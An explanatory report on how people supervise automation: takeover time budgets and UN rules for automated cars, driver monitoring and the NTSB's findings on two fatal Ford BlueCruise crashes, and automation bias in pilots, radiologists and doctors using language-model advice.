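| 14.0 s | 0.1% |

In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each made one takeover request a day, about 1,000 drivers a day would still not have acted after 10.3 seconds. These figures cover only the time to the first control action. If the manoeuvre took another 4 seconds, the time budget would have to be about 14 seconds to be long enough for 99% of these drivers.

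The calculation is less reliable for the slowest drivers, who matter most. A small experiment may include no sleeping drivers, and researchers often exclude people who never respond from the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that, for such reasons, their data cannot establish what time budget is safe. No practical time budget would be long enough for every driver, so the car needs a minimum-risk manoeuvre however long it waits.

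Critics also object that most of the evidence comes from people in simulators who are expecting a takeover request. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and 92 tested each participant under more than one condition. According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover than to their first, and half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. These differences may be larger for someone who has owned a car for months without receiving a request. On the other hand, participants may feel less urgency than they would on a road, because a simulated crash cannot hurt them.

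In 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. The test drivers expected to intervene, so they were probably faster than an owner watching a film would be. These results therefore don't settle how many seconds an ordinary driver needs. The experiments are better evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down than of that number.

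### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues used their collection to estimate the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. Their baseline was an urgent takeover from a Level 3 system, with an audible request and no other traffic to consider. The driver was doing a visual task with nothing in their hands.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
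| Driver holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Request without sound | 2.66 s |
| Request with vibration added | 1.80 s |
| Little urgency | 3.43 s |

In experiments that tested the effect directly, holding a device delayed drivers' takeover by an average of 1.33 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. A visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. Part of the reason may be that drivers need longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the request. The meta-analysis *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), which covers 42 papers, similarly found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands together delayed drivers more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind.

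Age had no consistent effect. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Traffic had a clearer effect in an experiment that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, so a time budget that is adequate in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic.

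A driver who is reading may not see a dashboard light, but a sound or vibration can reach them wherever they are looking. In the few experiments that made the comparison, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that signals people can feel, such as vibration, generally worked better than visual signals, especially during visually demanding tasks. Combining types of signal could improve response times further. Drivers often responded faster to signals through the hands than through the seat, although this depended on the circumstances. A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot feel it vibrate, so designers also need to consider where a driver's hands will be.

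Once a request is hard to miss, further signals add little. In another experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 seconds to a sound and 2.18 seconds to a vibration. They took 1.88 to 2.05 seconds with two kinds of signal together, and 1.95 seconds with all three. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, signals that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten average takeover times, though they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting driver preparation and training ahead of inventing new signals, and forbidding handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent.

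### The timing rules in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what happens if the driver does not respond.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal together with a sound, a haptic signal or both. Stops films and other non-driving activities on its own displays. Continues to drive. |
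| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the request and adds a haptic warning, if it has not already done so. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights. |
| After that | Slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². |

The driver can take control at any point in this sequence, subject to rules meant to prevent accidental deactivation. The car may slow down while it waits, but it should not normally stop during those first 10 seconds unless something is in its way. It may briefly brake harder than 4 m/s², for example to jolt the driver into paying attention.

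The 10-second wait does not apply to severe failures, such as a loss of electrical power or a fault in the brakes. The car may then begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately, because a damaged system might not be able to drive safely for another 10 seconds. It may also brake harder than 4 m/s². Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they will treat this way.

The rules for when the request must begin depend on what the car knows:

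- For a planned event, such as the motorway exit where the system must hand over, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the request must come as soon as the car detects it.
- For a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, the request must come as soon as the car detects the failure.

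These rules fit the evidence on signals reasonably well, since they never accept a purely visual request and require a haptic one within 4 seconds. But a car can stop a film only on its own screen. It cannot switch off a phone or take away a book, and handheld objects cause some of the longest delays. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over, which should exclude some people who would never respond in time.

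### The road works at 130 km/h

In the earlier motorway example, a car is driving itself towards road works at 130 km/h. If its map includes them, the car can treat them as a planned event. It must then have room for the 10-second wait and for the stop that follows:

distance = speed × 10 + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The car covers 361 metres during the wait. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres and about 9 seconds. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the road works, assuming the car does not slow down during the wait. If the car brakes at a gentler 2 m/s², the stop takes 326 metres and the request must come at least 687 metres ahead.

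| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the wait but quadruples the stopping distance. The first two rows show the top speeds of the Level 3 systems that BMW and Mercedes withdrew. At 130 km/h, the car needs information about the road works more than two and a half times as far ahead as at 60 km/h.

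In practice the car may have no information about the road works until its sensors detect them, and the United Nations regulation lists road construction as an example of an unplanned event. If the car detects the cones 400 metres ahead, it must request a takeover at once. Continuing at full speed for 10 seconds would leave it 39 metres to stop, which would require braking at about 17 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide.

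The car can solve this problem by slowing down as soon as it makes the request. If it brakes at about 1 m/s² for the first 10 seconds, it travels 313 metres and slows to 95 km/h. It can then stop in the remaining 87 metres by braking at 4 m/s². Braking early also helps a driver who does respond, because the car is moving more slowly and takes longer to reach the cones.

The regulation requires the system to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates. In an emergency, it may brake as hard as the car can. The driver of an approved car is therefore not supposed to be the only protection against a crash, unlike a simulator participant who has 5 seconds to avoid one. If the driver never responds, the car should usually stop, though stopping on a motorway has its own dangers.

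For road works known well in advance, designers could give drivers a preparatory notice before the takeover request, as TCAS does for pilots. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment with two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred 7 seconds between the warnings. When the interval was 9 seconds, they began paying more attention to their other task again.

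### Budgets adapted to the driver

Since drivers and situations differ so much, several researchers have proposed that the car calculate a budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver has taken control. If a car predicts that its driver will need 3 seconds to take control and the designers want a 5-second buffer, the car should make the request 8 seconds before the limit.

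To find a suitable time buffer, Liang and colleagues tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a fixed simulator. Each took over nine times at 100 km/h, across three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task. The request always came 7 seconds before a crash site, and the drivers avoided a collision every time. Heavier traffic made them brake and steer harder and feel that they had less time. The memory task made them less satisfied and brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly affect how hard they braked or steered.

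Drivers performed best, and felt safest, when they had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. But because the budget was always 7 seconds, only drivers who acted within about 2 seconds could have a buffer that long. The experiment therefore compared quick and slow responders, who may have differed in skill or in how difficult they found the situation. It also could not show that benefits level off after 6 seconds, because it hardly allowed longer buffers.

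After each takeover, the researchers asked how much more or less time the driver would have liked. They used the answers to propose a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule predicted drivers' preferred times with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. However, most drivers had wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have done better. None of the participants experienced time budgets set by this rule.

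The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. A designer would need to smooth out this jump and should probably add time when the prediction is uncertain. An adaptive budget would offer less benefit in cars approved under the United Nations regulation, because they must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting the minimum-risk manoeuvre. In those cars, it would mainly help drivers who need longer than that.

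A car can give a driver more notice only if it detects the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, a car that detects road works 400 metres ahead cannot give 15 seconds' notice to a driver who is slow to take over. But if it has already identified the driver as likely to be slow, it can reduce its speed beforehand. At 96 km/h, it would take 15 seconds to cover the same 400 metres.

### How well a car can predict readiness

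An adaptive time budget depends on how accurately the car predicts the driver's readiness. Cars can estimate readiness from the position of the driver's hands and feet, eye-tracking cameras, or wearable heart-rate sensors. In their review, Liang and colleagues consider steering and pedal sensors well validated but describe the evidence for wearable sensors as still emerging. They also recommend including traffic and other features of the situation, which improve predictions across different roads.

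The situation may matter more than the driver's state. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had people in a simulator take over for either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. Beforehand, the drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or had no extra task. With no extra task, the manoeuvre lasted about 15 seconds on average for a pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for a crash, and neither the conversation nor the memory task changed its length significantly. The longer manoeuvres were not necessarily worse, since a driver may have to wait for a pedestrian to cross. But a car could not have predicted this difference from a camera pointed only at the driver, and if it had allowed the same time for both hazards, that time would have been wrong for at least one of them.

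Predicting how well someone will drive is harder than detecting whether they have taken the wheel. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. It cites one model that predicted drivers' intention to take over, their timing and the quality of their driving with accuracies of 83% to 96%. Another model, built to distinguish good from bad control using only a 3-second window, scored 64% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A designer relying on predictions at that level would have little room to safely shorten the time a driver is given to take over.

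Sun and colleagues modelled what drivers do in the first seconds after they take control. Their model includes errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. It updates its estimates of these as the driver steers and brakes. In tests with 41 drivers, it identified more of the hazardous takeovers than versions that did not update, and identified them earlier. Because the model relies on the driver's first actions, it cannot be used to decide when the car should request a takeover, but it could help the car detect and correct a dangerous steering movement just afterwards.

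## Keeping a supervising person attentive

A driver using a Level 2 system has to watch the road for the whole journey because the system may fail to detect a hazard. The system usually works, so the driver spends hours watching for a rare failure.

### Why watching a reliable system is hard

People lose attention during a long, uneventful watch, as Bainbridge described, and they are also worse at seeing things they don't expect. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes laboratory studies in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could recognise it with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of video. When only 1% did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A stopped car on a flowing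 motorway is a rare hazard of this kind.

Monitoring an automatic system is harder for people who have other tasks to do at the same time. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people use a simple flight simulator in which an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People who only had to check the gauges were good at catching the missed faults, but those who also had to steer and manage fuel did much worse after about 20 minutes if the system's reliability had stayed constant. Researchers call this complacency. In a car, the competing task is often using a phone or reading a map.

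Trust also grows with each uneventful trip, and up to a point this is reasonable. If a driver knows nothing about a system beforehand and judges it only by experience, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure on the next trip at 1/(n + 2) after n trips without one. That is about 8% after 10 trips and 0.5% after 200. But the driver's experience covers only the situations they have met. A driver learns little from 200 trips in daytime traffic about how the car will respond to a vehicle stopped in a dark lane.

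In the introduction to Regulation 171, its rules for Level 2 cars, UNECE warns that the better the system is, the more drivers tend to trust it and the less they supervise it over time, and that some come to treat it as fully automated.

### How a car monitors its driver

The oldest method of checking a driver's attention is a sensor that measures steering torque, the small turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. It can't detect where the driver is looking, and drivers can fool some versions by hanging a weight on the wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's partial automation had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

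Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. Simple systems time each continuous glance away from the road and reset the timer when the driver looks back. Other systems add up glances away from the road over, say, 30 seconds, so they can detect a driver who repeatedly looks away for short periods.

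If the timer runs out, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, gives a visual message and usually a chime, then adds a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car slows to 10 km/h or stops. Some systems also have a lockout, which prevents the driver from using the automation again on that trip.

### The San Antonio crash

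BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on motorways Ford has approved and mapped. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it ran into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, and three people died.

The cars had little ability to prevent such crashes. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 105 km/h, it ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford wanted to avoid braking for signs and bridges, which the sensors can mistake for stopped cars at long range. A separate automatic emergency brake could operate at any speed, but only if the radar and camera together identified a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a detection for a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. The driver was in effect the only protection, but the owner's manual did not specifically explain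 the cruise control's limit.

On 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 120 km/h, slightly above the speed limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Its driver had a very high blood alcohol level, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and an attentive driver could have seen the car from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, away. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

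The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car's records show where he looked:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car gives a visual and audible alert because he has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 | The car gives a second alert for the same reason |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looks at the screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looks at the road |
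| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looks at the road |

Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The driver had looked at the road for 1 of the previous 5 seconds. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, as summarized by the NTSB, drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard and did not crash. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

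The San Antonio driver would have had to recognise the Honda about 3.2 seconds before impact to stop in time, even if he had responded in 1.5 seconds and braked fully. The 0.4-second glance that ended at that moment was therefore his last chance to avoid the crash by braking alone. After his next glance, he could still have slowed down or swerved.

### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 117 km/h, through a work zone with a limit of 72 km/h. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and its driver lost control. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the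 car.

The Ford had entered hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. It alerted the driver once for looking away, 26 seconds before impact, and recorded that she was looking at the road again 3 seconds later. According to the monitoring system, she looked ahead for all of the last 5 seconds. But a picture the driver-facing camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the wheel and her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone.

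Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The car's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the car gave it.

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober, had owned the car since it was new and understood the system. In Philadelphia, investigators estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was at least nearly twice the legal limit, and they could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. Her speed also mattered, because the road gave her a clear view of the Elantra for about 5 seconds, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. The swerving car may have blocked some of that view.

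The San Antonio driver was 26 minutes into his trip, and the Philadelphia driver had been in hands-free mode for less than a minute and a half, so neither crash fits the usual picture of attention fading during a long, dull watch. Both drivers were probably doing something else while the car drove, which has more to do with trust than with tiredness. Requiring regular breaks would probably not have prevented either crash.

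### What the monitoring missed

BlueCruise alerted drivers only after they had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance back reset the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the journey looking away without getting an alert. The system classified the driver as attentive in the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash.

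The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held up in front of the road. Investigators put a driver in another Mach-E, seated him in the same position as the Philadelphia driver, and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see a phone above the wheel.

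Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, addresses these problems with stricter conditions for its top ratings than Regulation 171 sets for approval.

| | BlueCruise in the two cars | Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP's top ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Manufacturer must have a strategy | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
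| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | At least 0.2 seconds, depending on the situation | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | No specific rule | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30, which exceeds Euro NCAP's 10-second limit. The records do not show whether he looked at the road for 2 seconds in between, which would have restarted the count. Another warning might not have helped, because he had already received two in half a minute and gone back to the screen each time.

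Shorter timers could also cause alarm fatigue, because drivers have good reasons to look away briefly, such as to check a mirror or read the speedometer. Counting glances over a longer period limits needless warnings better than shortening the timer, because it targets drivers who keep looking away.

### The recommendations and Ford's response

In letters of April 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford change the monitoring in its new vehicles to:

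- warn drivers about short looks away that add up over a longer period;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it;
- give alerts early enough, through more than one sense, to keep the time spent looking away to a minimum.

The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require such monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and asked the Department of Transportation to write design guidelines for these systems. It also wanted Ford to keep the emergency brake switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers could turn the brake off, although neither of these drivers had. Ford's speed-limiting cruise control was optional during BlueCruise and let drivers set a speed up to 32 km/h above the limit. The NTSB recommended tighter tolerances that account for traffic and the road. Regulation 171 already forbids a default setting above the speed limit the car has detected.

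The NTSB can only make recommendations. According to Skores, in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford said it would give them "serious consideration" and pointed out that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles and the timer to restart after brief glances.

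### Attention and availability

Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to check the driver's hands and eyes. The original 2024 text sets no conditions for hands-free driving and leaves space for later amendments to add them. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel must receive a warning within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the car can confirm that they are watching the road. For eyes, the latest permitted times are:

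1. After 5 seconds of looking away, the car tells the driver to look at the road.
2. After 8 seconds, it gives a stronger warning that includes a sound or vibration.
3. After 13 seconds, it tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed.
4. After 18 seconds, it starts bringing itself to a safe stop.

The car must also lock the driver out for the rest of the trip after prolonged inattention, at least if it has had to start such a stop more than once. This minimum is very lenient, because a driver reaches it only by twice ignoring every warning until the car begins to stop. The San Antonio driver, who looked up after each alert, would never have triggered the lockout.

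The United Nations rules for Level 3 cars, in Regulation 157, require less of the driver, who needs only to be available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver can respond. These signs may include blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. If the driver is unavailable, the car must give a warning at once. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

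| | Level 2, Regulation 171 | Level 3, Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| What the car checks | Whether the driver's hands and eyes are on the task | Whether the driver is able to respond to a request |
| Driver reading a book | Fails within seconds | Can pass, by blinking and moving |
| Driver who has fallen asleep | Car starts to stop after about 18 seconds with eyes off the road | Car starts to stop about 55 seconds after the last signs of availability |
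| Distance covered by then at 130 km/h | 650 metres | 2 kilometres |

The 55 seconds are the sum of the 30-second test, the 15-second warning and the usual 10-second wait after a takeover request. The longer delay is reasonable if the Level 3 car can drive safely for those 2 kilometres. In a Level 2 car, there may be nobody watching for hazards during the 650 metres, and the car may miss some of them.

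### Drivers who look but do not act

Better cameras can show where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver understands that they need to act. According to Regulation 171, current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is thinking about something else.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people each supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tested explicit instructions about the system's limits. The car then approached a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path and did nothing to avoid it. Although they were looking at the object, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed.

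The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. By the time they realised it would not, they could no longer avoid a collision. Such drivers would have passed every test in Regulation 171. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe, so the proportion of such drivers could be lower on a public road. But the experiment shows that drivers who look attentive can still fail to react in time, even when the reminders work and someone has explained the car's limits.

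### How drivers respond to monitoring

Field studies have repeatedly found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when partial automation is on. According to the NTSB's review of this research, they use phones and screens more and look away for longer than when driving manually. Drivers also did more of this with a later system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an earlier system from the same carmaker, so improving the automation had made supervision worse.

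Owners' opinions about what the systems can do also vary by brand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the brand, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable reported doing more unrelated things while the car drove.

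Reminders change drivers' behaviour, but drivers also adapt to them. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. On average, these drivers received an initial warning to put their hands on the wheel every 5.1 kilometres, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. They usually nudged the wheel quickly enough to prevent a stronger warning. As they gained experience, they took their hands off again sooner after each warning ended. Their responses were therefore better evidence that they had learned what the sensor required than that they were paying attention to the road.

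The sample was small and the system relied on steering torque, so the result may not apply to camera-based systems. Still, the Philadelphia driver may have learned something similar, since the NTSB believes she probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. Designers who test a monitoring system should therefore observe people who have used it for weeks. Counting answered warnings would be misleading, because a driver can answer every one while watching very little of the road.

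### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Carmakers argue that the systems are safe when people use them properly. Ford told The Wall Street Journal, in *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. It said it had found no sign of confusion among customers since the launch, and that nearly everyone in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. The NTSB considered Ford's camera an improvement on steering sensors alone and approved of its decision to restrict hands-free driving to suitable roads. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated Ford's system, BlueCruise, favourably against its competitors.

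Ford's earlier research shows why the condition "if drivers pay attention" matters. The Wall Street Journal reviewed company documents on a 2018 study in which more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system. Four in five missed the first warning, a flashing green light, but noticed later ones. In a 2019 study of Ford's own system, 60% wrongly believed the car would correct itself if it drifted out of its lane, and 10% did not respond to the first prompts to take control. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before launch. General Motors says the 2018 study does not reflect its current system.

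The distance drivers have covered with BlueCruise is weak evidence of its safety. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers reached 1 billion miles in autumn 2026. To judge safety, researchers would need to know how many crashes occurred over those miles and how many would have occurred on the same roads without BlueCruise. The number of crashes is uncertain, partly because carmakers do not always learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

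A comparison of similar cars is more informative. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS (2024) compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After she accounted for other differences, such as headlights, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. She concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

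Her study covered cars from the 2013 to 2019 model years, before BlueCruise, and counted cars as having the feature whether or not drivers were using it. If people used it for only a small part of their driving, even a sizeable benefit or harm might not show up in the totals. The result counts against claims of a large overall safety benefit, but it does not show that using partial automation is as safe as driving manually.

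Emergency braking has better evidence behind it, and it can still help when a supervisor fails. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 100 km/h, including at night, and to at least start braking automatically at speeds up to 145 km/h. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 119 km/h, close to the speed in the San Antonio crash, would hit a stationary vehicle at about 63 km/h if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h. Even if the driver never looked up, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from 76% to less than 1%.

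## Preventing uncritical acceptance of machine advice

A driver supervising a car usually has to spot hazards unprompted, but many other operators start from a machine's answer. A radiologist may open a scan on which software has already circled a suspicious spot, and a pilot may read a message identifying which engine is on fire. They must then decide whether the machine is right, and automation bias makes them agree with it too readily.

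Uncritical acceptance of machine advice causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, for instance by shutting down a healthy engine. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a tumour outside the area it circled on a scan.

People can make either error without looking at the evidence, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls weak automation bias, or after seeing evidence that contradicts the machine, which it calls strong automation bias. Designers who make the evidence easier to reach may help people who haven't looked at it, but not people who looked and deferred anyway.

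### The flight-simulator experiments

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that half the students had only the instruments, which were always right, while the other half also had an automated aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions but sometimes failed. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

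Both groups could see the same events on the same gauges, so the aid must have changed how carefully students looked. Skitka drew this conclusion in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, and also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), found that professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits made these errors too. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember supporting signs that had not been there. Investigators therefore can't rely on an operator's sincere account of having checked the evidence.

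In *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. They linked it to complacency in monitoring, since both involve paying too little attention to the evidence.

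### Wrong advice in medicine

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

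| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it probably overstates the harm of bad advice relative to no advice. The 30% error rate is also artificial. Readers might distrust a system that was wrong so often, or might check a more reliable one even less.

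Very experienced readers were less swayed by wrong AI advice than inexperienced readers in an experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans, with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it among inexperienced readers, but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. The study had only three readers at each level of experience, so it is weak evidence that experts are safe from wrong advice.

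Language models create a similar problem with written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

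Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only for the three patients whose recommendations contained errors, the drop averaged about 28 points for those patients.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the AI label. Errors of commission (following wrong advice) may therefore partly reflect a general readiness to take advice, while automation may be a distinctive cause of errors of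 omission (missing what the system fails to flag), as Skitka found.

Some experiments also overstate the problem by using people with no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

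### When advice helps overall

Wrong-advice experiments measure what happens when the machine fails, but a hospital also needs to know how often it fails. Let e be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, G the accuracy gained from right advice, and H the accuracy lost from wrong advice, both compared with no advice. Advice improves average accuracy if

(1 − e) × G > e × H

which rearranges to

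e < G / (G + H)

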